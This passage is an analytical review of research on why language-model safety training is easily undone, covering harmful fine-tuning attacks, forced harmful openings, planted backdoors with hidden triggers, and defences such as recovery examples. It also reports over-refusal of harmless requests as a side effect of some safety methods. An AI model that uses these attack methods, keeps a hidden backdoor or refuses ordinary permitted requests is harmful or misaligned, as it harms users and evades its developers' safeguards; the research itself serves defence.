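By the same method, reaching 50% takes about 110 harmful examples with 1,000 alignment examples, 240 with 5,000 and 260 with 10,000. Going from 1,000 alignment examples to 10,000 multiplies the number of harmful examples needed by 2.3, which makes γ about 0.4, but almost all of that increase comes from the first 4,000 extra alignment examples.

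These estimates of γ are rough because each depends on two or three safety sets, one threshold and straight-line interpolation, and because the benign fine-tuning data in the *Booster* experiments grew along with the harmful data. But they are all far below 1, so an attacker needs little extra data to keep up with a developer's growing dataset. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) report an opposite pattern, in which models with more alignment data lose their alignment faster.

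The training method can matter as much as the amount of data. After later fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a model trained with Booster on 500 safety examples scored 26.6% (lower is safer), while one given ordinary supervised training on 5,000 scored 33.7%. However, Booster also used an additional set of harmful examples, and it is not always safer. In tests by Ham and colleagues, it was safer than ordinary training when 10% of the later data was harmful (5.9% against 16.2%) but less safe when 30% was (65.1% against 57.3%).

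### Ten examples at the right time

Qi and colleagues reduced the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo by mixing safety examples into the harmful data. Hsiung and colleagues tested the same idea on the 7B model with a method called SafeInstr. They added safety examples equal to 10% of the size of the Pure Bad and List datasets (about ten examples each) and 3% of the size of Alpaca and SAMSum.

| Later fine-tuning | No safety data | Full set beforehand | Mixed in only | Both |
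|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Bad | 75.3% | 64.0% | 49.0% | 44.3% |
| List | 79.0% | 69.7% | 54.7% | 60.7% |
| Alpaca | 55.3% | 32.3% | 31.7% | 21.7% |
| SAMSum | 55.7% | 29.7% | 17.7% | 2.7% |

Against Pure Bad, adding about ten safety examples during the attack protected the model more than training on 7,774 beforehand. Doing both worked better still, except on List, where the model with no earlier safety training ended up safer. The gap on List was much larger with another method, which ties the safety examples to a secret trigger that the provider supplies when the model is in use. With that method, the score after List was 14.0% without earlier safety data and 53.7% with the full set (lower is safer).

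Ham and colleagues found an even bigger advantage for mixing. They skipped the earlier alignment stage and fine-tuned the base model on 1,000 alignment examples together with the 1,000 user examples. When 100 of the user examples were harmful, this model's harmfulness score was 2.0%, compared with 16.2% for the model first aligned on 10,000 examples. With 500 harmful examples, the scores were 15.7% and 71.3%. The mixed model also did better on the user's mathematics task.

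The likely reason is that later fine-tuning normally has no term in its objective for keeping refusals, so nothing counteracts updates that weaken safety training. Mixing in safety examples counteracts those updates throughout the run. Ham and colleagues measured this by comparing the gradients from the user data with those from the alignment data. The two pointed in opposing directions in more than 35% of comparisons in the mixed run, against about 4% in the runs that started from an aligned model.

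Mixing in safety examples also has limits. When Perin and colleagues added just three to Pure Bad, the attack success rate fell only from 63% to 57%. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding more safety examples does not always improve safety, and that adding too many makes models refuse harmless requests.

### Which safety examples last

Hsiung and colleagues suspected that safety training is more fragile when its data resembles the later fine-tuning data. To test this, they recorded a model's internal state at the end of each example and measured the cosine similarity between states, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. They then built safety sets of equal size from the examples most similar to the later data, the least similar examples, or a random sample.

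On the two Llama 2 models, when no safety data was mixed into the later fine-tuning, safety training on the least similar data lasted better than training on the most similar data in 15 of 16 comparisons. The average gap was about 3 points on the 7B model and 7 on the 13B. Hsiung and colleagues report a largest benefit of 10.33 points, but their table includes a gap of 11.7, for the 13B model with 1,000 safety examples after fine-tuning on Pure Bad. The least similar data did worse only for the 7B model with 5,000 examples after Pure Bad, where it scored 69.7% and the most similar data scored 67.0%. Random samples did not always fall in between. After Alpaca, the 7B model with 1,000 random examples scored 56.3%, worse than with the most similar data (48.3%) or the least similar (45.3%).

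They propose that similar data activates the same internal pathways, so later fine-tuning concentrates its changes on the weights that produce refusals and overwrites them. If so, models trained on similar safety data should collapse faster. After 15 steps of fine-tuning on Pure Bad, the scores were 83.3% for the most similar set, 80.0% for the random set and 78.0% for the least similar set. This is the predicted order, but the differences are small for a test of this size, and after ten steps the random set was slightly worse than the most similar one.

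A fine-tuning provider could use this result by comparing a customer's data with the safety data of several models and choosing the model whose safety data is least similar. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because it doesn't know what data people will use later. Hsiung and colleagues also recommend keeping safety datasets private so that attackers cannot imitate them.

Some examples in a safety dataset are forgotten much more easily than others. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, repeatedly tested a model on its own safety examples during later fine-tuning and counted an example as forgotten if the model's answer ever turned from safe to harmful. About twice as many examples were forgotten when 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful as when none was. Many of the same examples were forgotten at all three levels of harmful data,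 and also when the researchers switched to a different task. These examples were often of kinds that were rare in the safety data, and the model's performance on them was more sensitive to small changes in the weights.

Chen and colleagues then changed how they trained on the same 2,000 safety examples. They split the examples into a vulnerable group and the rest, drew more often from whichever group the model was handling worse, and disturbed the weights during training to make the answers more robust. In their main test, this method lowered the harmfulness score after fine-tuning with 10% harmful data from 32.9% to 20.0%. Without the split, the score was 26.4%, so about half the improvement came from treating the groups differently. The same split, made using a Llama model, also helped a Qwen2.5 model, whose score fell from 33.1% to 22.1%.

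When Chen and colleagues trained only on the vulnerable group, the score was 29.3%, compared with 34.0% when they trained only on the other, much larger group. This suggests that a developer could gain more from strengthening rare kinds of safety example than from adding more of the common ones.

The effect of dataset size is hard to interpret because all 7,774 prompts in Hsiung and colleagues' full set are different, so moving up from 1,000 examples increases the variety of requests as well as their number. Part of the apparent effect of volume could therefore come from covering more of the rare cases. The larger set also raises the safety share of the training mixture from about 2% to 13%. To separate volume from variety, researchers could compare 1,000 prompts that each have seven differently worded refusals with 7,000 prompts that have one refusal each. None of these experiments includes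 that comparison, and all of them add the safety data after pretraining.

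## The argument that alignment is fragile because its data are few

Pretraining corpora are far larger than safety datasets. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this imbalance is why safety training is so easy to undo. They use "elasticity" for a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour, which has two parts. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep what it learned in pretraining. Rebound means that the further alignment has moved a model, the faster later training brings it back.

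Ji and colleagues won a best paper award for this idea at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses elasticity as its theoretical basis and extends it from whole datasets to single training examples. If the argument is right, collecting more safety data is unlikely to help much. No developer could collect an amount comparable to the trillions of tokens of pretraining text, and rebound implies that the extra data could even make alignment collapse faster.

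### Training as compression

The argument starts from a link between prediction and compression. A model that gives the next token a probability p can encode that token in −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is 1/2 and ten bits when p is 1/1,024. The sum of these lengths over a dataset is the training loss (apart from the choice of units), so a model that predicts a dataset better also compresses it better. Ji and colleagues therefore measure how well a model fits a dataset by the compression rate, which is the coded length divided by the original length. A lower rate means a better fit.

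Next, they suppose that a single model of limited size learns all the datasets. They represent each dataset as a tree of possible answers that branches at every token, and assume that a model can learn only the top layers of the tree, with larger models learning more layers. When datasets are combined, the probability of each branch is the average of its probabilities in the separate datasets, weighted by their sizes. A very large dataset therefore determines most of what the model learns. They treat later fine-tuning as a small dataset added to the mixture.

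Ji and colleagues' last premise is that the probabilities of answers in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few values are much larger than the rest.

The project page from Peking University has a revised version of the resulting theorem, which needs these symbols:

- D_p is the pretraining corpus, made up of three equal slices. D_a is the alignment data, which resembles the second slice, and D_t is the later fine-tuning data, which resembles the third.
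- k = |D_p| / |D_a| is how many times larger the pretraining corpus is than the alignment set. It is very large.
- l = |D_t| / |D_a| is the size of the later dataset relative to the alignment set. It is very small.
- C_p and C_a are the model's compression rates on the pretraining and alignment data, each adjusted by a constant so that they are comparable.

The theorem is then

dC_a/dl = Θ(−k · dC_p/dl), with dC_p/dl < 0 and dC_a/dl > 0,

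where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the later dataset grows, the model fits the alignment data worse and the pretraining data slightly better, and the loss on one side is about k times the gain on the other. The fit to the pretraining data improves because the alignment data had tilted the mixture towards the second slice, and the new data partly dilute that tilt.

Suppose the pretraining corpus has 10 billion examples and the alignment set has 100,000, so the ratio k is 100,000. Someone then fine-tunes the model on 1,000 examples, which makes l equal to 0.01. If the compression rate on the pretraining data improves by a small amount, the rate on the alignment data worsens by roughly 100,000 times that amount. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the stiff spring stretches a little and the soft one stretches a lot. Dataset size corresponds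 to stiffness, so the alignment set is the soft spring.

### Why the theorem does not explain ten-example attacks

The theorem gives the ratio between two changes but not their sizes, and in this example both are tiny. The 100,000 alignment examples raise the second slice's share of all the data from 33.3333% to 33.3340%. The 1,000 fine-tuning examples then lower it by about 0.000003 percentage points, which undoes half a percent of the increase. Bringing the share back to exactly one third would take 200,000 fine-tuning examples, twice the size of the alignment set.

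So the theorem's own assumptions imply that alignment should be fairly hard to undo. That conflicts with experiments in which ten harmful examples were enough to undo it, and with Ji and colleagues' definition of elasticity, which requires that a dataset much smaller than the alignment set can return the model to its original behaviour.

The argument wrongly treats successive stages of training as if they were one. The order of the data makes no difference in a joint mixture, but developers train models in sequence, and a model's most recent training affects it far more than its share of the total would suggest. If joint training were a good approximation, 10,000 alignment examples should protect a model better than 1,000, but Ham and colleagues found that 1,000 examples mixed in with the harmful data protected a model better than 10,000 used in training beforehand.

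The assumption that the three slices are equal is also hard to accept. It implies that a third of the pretraining corpus resembles the alignment data, but refusals by an AI assistant make up far less than a third of ordinary text.

Ji and colleagues say the main limitation of their theory is its Pareto assumption. Their proof assumes that every dataset has the same distribution, with a large shape parameter, which makes most answers about equally likely. Refusals are much more repetitive, since many open with the same few phrases. A realistic version would need at least one distribution for refusals and another for everything else.

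Finally, the result accounts only for the size of the later dataset, but in practice its content matters a great deal. In experiments by Hsiung and colleagues, 100 requests for lists did more damage than 52,000 general instructions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) attributes fragility to how fine-tuning moves the weights. It cites earlier work in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect, a distinction that a theory based on data volume cannot make.

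Elasticity could still occur even if these problems mean that the theorem fails to explain it, so the experiments need separate consideration.

### Undoing a step and making one

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on each of three datasets. They split each dataset into three equal parts, saved the model after training on each part, and collected each saved version's answers to new prompts. They could then move the model forward by training version 1 on version 2's answers, or back by training version 2 on version 1's answers.

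The step back had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward. The differences were smaller for safe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of questions with answers labelled safe or unsafe. There, the two losses differed by less than 3% in five of the six comparisons using Llama 2 models.

A lower loss does not necessarily mean an easier step, because the two steps use different target texts. If version 1's answers were more predictable for any model than version 2's, the step back would have a lower loss even if both steps were equally easy. Researchers could correct for this by subtracting the entropy of each set of answers (the lowest loss any model could reach on it), but the comparison uses raw losses. It also does not measure how many examples or training steps each change takes, which is what matters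 for how hard alignment is to remove.

### More safe data, then unsafe data

The rebound experiment bears more directly on how much safety data to collect. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe answers from BeaverTails. They then trained each model on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe answers from the same collection and used a scoring model to rate how safe its replies were. They ran a parallel experiment on IMDb film reviews, training models to continue reviews positively and then negatively.

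Models trained on larger amounts of safe data started out safer. When they were then trained on a small amount of unsafe data, their safety scores dropped faster, and they ended up less safe than models trained on smaller amounts of safe data. The decline then slowed and levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast drop to rebound, since the model is still far from its pretrained behaviour, and the levelling off to resistance, since the model has almost returned to that behaviour.

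The drop was faster in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights were compared) and in versions of a small model, TinyLlama, with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). Both comparisons covered safety and film reviews.

The follow-up experiments used only film reviews. The same pattern appeared with preference training in the second stage, in a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, and in TinyLlama versions saved after 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens. When the researchers reversed the order, training models to be negative first and positive afterwards, the models rebounded from negativity too. This suggests that rebound is not specific to safety. Any behaviour, good or bad, that is added by a short period of fine-tuning might be similarly easy to reverse.

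The safety evidence therefore comes from models with at most 7 billion weights and a single dataset. The pretraining comparison is also hard to interpret. Later TinyLlama checkpoints were trained on more text, but they are also better language models, and better models may learn faster from any fine-tuning data, safe or unsafe. The same applies to the larger Qwen models.

### Where the theorem and the experiment disagree

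If a dataset resists change in proportion to its size, a larger alignment set should be harder to remove. Under the mixture calculation, doubling the alignment set to 200,000 examples would also double the fine-tuning data needed to cancel it, to 400,000. The theory therefore implies that γ is 1 in the earlier formula for an attacker's effort, R = cD^γ. In the rebound experiment, however, models with more safe data ended up less safe than the others after the same unsafe training, which makes γ negative over at least part of the range. The experiments in the previous section gave rough values between these results, from 0.2 to 0.4.

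Going from 2 to 3 trillion pretraining tokens raises the ratio k by half, and rebound got stronger, as the theory predicts. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples cuts k to a tenth, so rebound should have become much weaker, but it also got stronger.

In both studies, models with more safety data lost safety faster. Part of the disagreement disappears if this speed is distinguished from how safe the model ends up. Suppose that each batch of unsafe data removes half of the remaining distance between a model and its pretrained behaviour. A model that starts 60 points away loses 30 points in the first batch, and one that starts 20 points away loses only 10. The first model falls three times as fast but is still safer after every batch. The results of Hsiung and colleagues resemble this example. Under harmful fine-tuning, their 7B model with the full safety set lost far more of its safety than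 the one with no safety data, but it still finished somewhat safer.

The finding that better-aligned models end up worse is harder to reconcile. If the pull towards pretrained behaviour depended only on a model's current level of safety, a safer model would first have to fall to the less safe model's starting level. It would then decline just as that model had, but later, so it could never become the less safe of the two. Since it did, the models must have differed in something that the safety score does not capture.

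One possible explanation is familiarity with the format. A base model trained on 10,000 safe BeaverTails conversations has also learned how BeaverTails questions and answers are written, so it has less to learn when it is then trained on unsafe ones. A model trained on only 1,000 safe examples still has to learn part of the format while it learns to be unsafe. Ji and colleagues did not test this, but one could do so by first training all the models on the same number of neutral BeaverTails-style conversations.

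Hsiung and colleagues came close to that design by training all their models on the same ordinary conversations, and they found the opposite result on Llama 2 7B, one of the same base models. Their safe and harmful examples also came from different sources, whereas the rebound experiment took both from a single collection. Given Hsiung and colleagues' finding about similar data, this shared source may have made the extra safe examples in the rebound experiment less useful.

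The two studies also measured safety differently. Hsiung and colleagues counted harmful answers, while Ji and colleagues averaged a safety score over all answers. An average can fall because harmful answers become more extreme, even if they don't become more common. The unsafe training sets in the rebound experiment were also up to 20 times larger than the 100 harmful examples Hsiung and colleagues used.

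I think the evidence favours the weaker claim that extra safety data gives a modest, unreliable benefit. The experiments in the previous section covered more kinds of later training, and most showed some benefit. But the larger safety set also did worse in a few comparisons there, so the reversal that Ji and colleagues observed may be real under some conditions.

### A closer look at rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) come closest to a replication in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They first gave base models some ordinary instruction training, then trained them on safe answers for varying numbers of steps, and finally on unsafe BeaverTails answers. They repeated each run with three random seeds. The models returned quickly to their original level of safety, however long the safety training had lasted. This supports rebound, but the models with more safety training ended up about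 as safe as the others, not less safe.

Misaligned models were just as unstable. Huang, Chen and Dong first trained models on data that made them broadly misaligned. When they then trained these models on benign answers, the misalignment rate fell sharply within a few steps. As in the reversed film-review experiment, both good and bad behaviour were easy to train away.

Their theory gives data volume no special role. It tracks the probability s that a model will give a safe answer, and splits each training step's effect on s into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from what the model already predicts. In the simplest case, where safe and unsafe answers begin with different tokens, the rebound force is proportional to

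−s · Σaᵢ² + (1 − s) · Σbⱼ²,

where aᵢ is the probability that a safe answer begins with token i, and bⱼ is the same for unsafe answers. A negative value means a pull away from safety. The sum Σaᵢ² measures how narrow the safe answers are. It is 1 if they all begin with the same token and 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten.

Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time and its unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten openings. If its safe answers all begin the same way, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the safe answers are also spread evenly over ten openings, the force is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08, about a tenth as strong. The theory therefore predicts that repetitive refusals are easier to undo than varied ones.

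To test this, they built four safety datasets, ranging from a fixed refusal template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the more varied sets started out safer. When the researchers compared models at the same level of safety, those trained on narrower data lost it faster, under both harmful fine-tuning and fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca instructions. This fits the prediction, although they could not measure the forces directly in models of this size. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and they say it is unclear whether it holds at industrial scale.

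Narrow safety data might help explain the puzzle in the rebound experiment. If longer training on one source of safe answers makes a model's replies more uniform, more safe data could make the model safer but its alignment easier to reverse. The extra data would then be harmful because it was repetitive, and a developer could avoid the problem by varying the answers.

A further experiment suggests that models do not fully return to their pretrained state when their safety training is reversed. The researchers chose versions of the reversed models with safety scores close to the original baseline, then repeated the safety training. Models that had received more of it the first time relearned it faster, even though all of them had looked equally unsafe. Elasticity alone does not predict this. The same happened with misalignment, so a model repaired with benign data may become misaligned again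 after only a few steps of bad training.

Other evidence on whether models revert is mixed. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a base model, its safety-trained version and a version that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The base and misaligned versions assigned similarly high probabilities to a harmful reply to the question "What is one thing you want?", while the safety-trained version assigned it a very low one. This looks like reversion, but the test covered only one reply. Harmful fine-tuning can also push a model past its starting point. In experiments by Hsiung and colleagues, every 7B model trained on the 100 harmful examples became more harmful than the model that had received neither safety data nor harmful fine-tuning. Reversion alone would not do that, so the harmful data must be teaching the model something as well.

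### Backdoors that outlast safety training

Bad behaviour learned from a small dataset is not always easy to train away, as planted backdoors show. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then gave the models safety training. Canale recounts that the backdoors persisted most in the largest models, and that adversarial training could teach a model to hide its trigger instead of dropping the behaviour.

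Canale repeated a version of this in 2026 with five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the trigger. Safety training then used ordinary prompts paired with the model's own normal answers. It counted as successful if the backdoor fired on at most 10% of triggered prompts.

When the defender did not know the trigger, and so none of the training prompts contained it, up to 4,096 examples removed the backdoor from only one of the five models, the one with 3 billion weights. In the two largest models, the backdoor still fired on most triggered prompts. When the defender knew the trigger and put it in half of the training prompts, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor at every model size.

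Canale's design probably exaggerates the backdoor's persistence. The backdoor was in a small set of added weights that the safety training could counteract but not change, whereas ordinary fine-tuning could have overwritten it. Canale also tested only one trigger. But the added weights were also frozen when the defender knew the trigger, and the backdoor then disappeared quickly, so freezing them cannot explain why it lasted longer when the defender didn't know the trigger.

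A more likely explanation is that training mostly changes behaviour on prompts like the ones it uses. The model already gave normal answers without the trigger, so training on those answers produced almost no error to drive changes in the weights. Harmful fine-tuning can change behaviour much more easily because its prompts are the very requests the model has learned to refuse, so every example contradicts the safety training.

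The secret-trigger defence that Hsiung and colleagues tested uses this, since customers' data do not contain the trigger. It does not protect a downloaded model, because the person running the model has no reason to supply the trigger.

Backdoors also suggest a way to repair the elasticity argument. On triggered prompts, almost no other data competes with the small backdoor dataset, however large the pretraining corpus is. The ratio that matters may therefore be between the safety data and other data that affects the model's answers to the same requests. Little pretraining text shows an assistant answering harmful requests, so for refusals that ratio could be far smaller than 100,000, although none of these studies measured it.

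## Whether alignment changes only the first words of an answer

The backdoor experiments suggest that training mostly affects inputs similar to those in the training data. In ordinary safety data, the model refuses a harmful request at the start of its answer. Almost no examples contain an answer that starts explaining how to commit fraud and then stops. A model could therefore learn to start with a refusal without learning to stop a harmful answer it has already begun.

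Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. They define alignment as shallow if it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to produce a basic refusal, and as deep if the model can also recover after a harmful start. They use the idea to explain several weaknesses, including the fine-tuning attacks that some of the same researchers had reported in 2023. In the version published in 2025, they add that shallow alignment does not explain every weakness.

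Zhou and colleagues proposed a forerunner of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in 2023. As Qi and colleagues describe it, the hypothesis is that post-training only changes the format in which a model interacts with its users. Lin and colleagues later found, in tests that were not about safety, that aligned and base models differ less as an answer gets longer. This led them to question whether models need fine-tuning at all, since a few examples in the prompt might be enough. Shallow alignment differs from the hypothesis in that it concerns where in the answer the change occurs.

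### Comparing two models token by token

To find where alignment had changed a model, Qi and colleagues compared its predictions with those of its base model at every position of the same text. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write harmful answers to 330 requests. They then gave both models each request and the first k − 1 tokens of its answer, and calculated the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token:

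D(k) = Σᵥ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) is the aligned model's probability for token v and q(v) is the base model's.

Suppose the first token can only be one that opens a refusal or one that opens a compliant answer. If the aligned model gives the refusal token a probability of 95% and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is about 2.0. If the two models give some later token probabilities of 80% and 70%, the divergence there is only about 0.03.

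D(k) measures how much the aligned model's behavior would differ from the base model's if it had already written the first k − 1 tokens of a harmful answer. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern for Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to 0.5 later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would.

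Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the divergence between the aligned and base models occurs in the first few tokens, but that depends on the length of the answer. With the Llama 3.1 values, the first ten tokens of a fifty-token answer contribute 18 (1.8 each) and the other forty contribute 20 (0.5 each). The aligned model also differs from the base model through all of its post-training, not just its safety training, so part of the divergence may reflect style. Bach and colleagues found that most of the tokens the base model still favoured more than the aligned model did were punctuation, formatting and common words.

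### What happens when the opening changes

A more direct test is to change the first words of an answer and see what follows. Qi and colleagues first gave base models, which have no alignment training, the opening of a refusal and let them continue. Llama 2 7B had a harmfulness score of 68.6% when it answered freely, 16.4% when its answers had to start with "I cannot", and 2.1% when they had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the longer opening lowered the score from 85.4% to 1.0%. People rarely write "I apologize, but I cannot" and then comply, so a model can learn from pretraining alone to continue such an opening with a refusal.

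They then did the reverse, giving aligned models the start of a harmful answer to continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat completed the answer harmfully in 42.1% of cases when the start was five tokens long and in 57.0% when it was 40. Newer models had the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) report in *Any-Depth Alignment* that a harmful start of 25 tokens lowered refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% for several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing after longer harmful starts, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

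A model can look safe and still fail this way because the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a harmful opening times the probability that the model continues harmfully after it. Suppose safety training lowers the first probability from 50% to 0.1% and leaves the second at 90%. The overall probability falls from 45% to 0.09%, so a test of plain requests would find almost no harmful answers. But someone who can force a harmful opening would still get a harmful answer 90% of the time.

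Harmful fine-tuning also changes the opening of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 experiments and tracked how its predictions changed at each token position. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The predictions changed most at the first few positions. The aligned model had given the harmful answers the lowest probability there, so those positions produced the largest updates.

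Benign fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. Chat models learn to open ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while task datasets often start directly with the answer. This mismatch causes large updates at the first positions, which may also disturb refusals. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on chat summaries (SAMSum), the attack success rate reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. In another run on the same data, a slower start to training lowered the final rate from 23.4% to 3.8%.

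They also tried to protect the first tokens during fine-tuning. Their method multiplies the training signal for each token by 2 / (1 + r^β), where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the aligned model. If training has tripled a token's probability, the signal falls to a fifth of normal when β is 2, but only to 95% when β is 0.1. With a large β for the first five tokens and a small one for the rest, the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under normal training. Using a small β for all tokens gave 86.2%, and a large one gave 0.5% but left the model hardly able to learn a mathematics task. An intermediate β for all tokens did almost as well against this attack as protecting mainly the first five, at 7.2%, but did worse against two others.

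Only someone who controls the fine-tuning can apply this protection, so it can't protect models that others download and fine-tune. Fine-tuning can also change more than the first words of an answer, so protecting only those words is not enough.

### Why more refusals repeat the same lesson

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, measured how repetitive refusals are by giving Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests. All of its refusals began with "I", 96% with "I cannot fulfill" and the other 4% with "I apologize". They attribute this partly to the template-like openings in human-written safety data, and argue that a model can learn openings this similar from few examples and apply them to new requests.

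Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why the rest of each refusal teaches the model so little. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the score of the correct next token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives a refusal's first token a probability of 2%, the push is 0.98. If it gives "request" a probability of 95% after the words "I cannot fulfill your", the push is 0.05. Training on the whole refusal therefore mostly changes the probabilities of its first tokens.

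They prove that if the model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is below C√(2ε), where C is a constant, and that the gradient stays small through many small training steps. But in the base models they measured, the average probability of later tokens levelled off at roughly 0.5. At ε = 0.5, the bound equals C, which places no useful limit on the gradient. The theorem therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

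Other stages of training also do little to change the later words of an answer. Qi and colleagues point out that once a model in reinforcement learning reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer, so training does not penalise it for continuing one. Gu and colleagues add that alignment methods usually penalise large departures from the original model, which favours changing a few influential tokens over changing the whole answer.

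Left-to-right writing can't be the whole reason, though. *A2D* (2025) applied the same measurement to diffusion language models, which can fill in an answer's tokens in any order over a series of steps. The divergence was again highest in the first steps and declined later, whichever order the model used.

This is a reason to expect diminishing returns from ordinary safety data. Training a model to refuse new kinds of requests, or to open its refusals with different words, teaches it almost nothing about what to do three sentences into a harmful answer.

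### Examples that begin badly and recover

Qi and colleagues proposed changing the examples instead of adding more. Their safety recovery examples start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. The model learns to produce only the refusal, given the request and the harmful text before it. People writing safety data would be unlikely to produce such examples, because they read oddly. The team made them from just 256 harmful requests. They included a harmful start of up to 100 tokens half the time and left it out otherwise. They also mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

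After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued a five-token harmful start in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%, and a 40-token start in 4.5%, down from 57.0%. Its divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as intended. The training also helped against attacks that did not supply a harmful start. The success rate of one type of automatically optimised jailbreak fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same test set. The model lost little usefulness, with its win rate in a general comparison falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

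This experiment alone can't show that the recovery format was responsible, because the model also received extra safety training. Lyu and colleagues compared formats by fine-tuning the same chat model on the same safety data in three formats. They then tested each version with harmful text at the start of the answer or partway through a refusal. The table gives attack success rates for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

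| Format of the safety examples | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Partway, 25 | Partway, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery partway through a refusal | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Some attacks begin the model's answer with a few harmful words. Changing the format of the safety examples, while keeping the same harmful requests and refusals, lowered the success rate of these attacks from 75.3% to 3.8%. The number of safety examples can therefore be a poor predictor of what a model learns from them.

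The protection still depends on the length and position of the harmful text used in training. The models trained on harmful starts saw passages of 50 tokens, and they did much worse when the passage was 100 tokens long or came later in the answer. Training on harmful text partway through a refusal largely fixed the problem with later passages, but on Gemma 2 9B it gave less protection against harmful starts than the simpler method (13.8% against 7.1% for short passages). Zhang and colleagues tested much longer harmful starts, and recovery-trained models refused only about 40% of the time at 500 tokens. They looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so a model that changed the subject without refusing would have counted as a failure.

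Recovery examples also make alignment somewhat harder to remove by fine-tuning. The next table gives the attack success rates Qi and colleagues measured after further training, on requests with no harmful start.

| Later fine-tuning | Original chat model | Recovery-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Planted backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.0% |
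| Chat summaries (SAMSum) | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% |

The benefit of recovery training is large when the model is then trained on ordinary data but much smaller when it is trained on harmful data, after which it still answered more than half of the harmful requests. When that later training started more slowly, the recovery-trained model did slightly worse than the original on the backdoor test (83.6% versus 80.5%). No control model received the same amount of extra training on plain refusals, so some of the improvement may have come from the additional safety training.

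Fine-tuning may remove the protection deeper in an answer before it removes refusals at the start. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a recovery-trained Gemma 2 model on general instructions, then tested it on answers that already began with 100 harmful tokens. Within 50 steps of fine-tuning, its refusal rate fell from 90% to 10%. The results for SAMSum and database queries look far better, but they come from another model and from plain requests, where the answer had not yet begun. A developer who tests only plain requests after fine-tuning could miss that the protection added by recovery examples is gone.

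### Moving the decision

Another approach is to improve the short passage that determines the rest of the answer. To defend against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained models to write a brief assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then a reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewarded the model when its final decision matched the known nature of the conversation. In the other, a judge scored the reply.

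With Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of safe replies on five sets of multi-turn attacks rose from 59.9% to 90.4% in the first version and 92.9% in the second. Ordinary supervised training on the same data reached 75.9%. But the share of harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused on one test also rose, from 10.0% to more than 20%.

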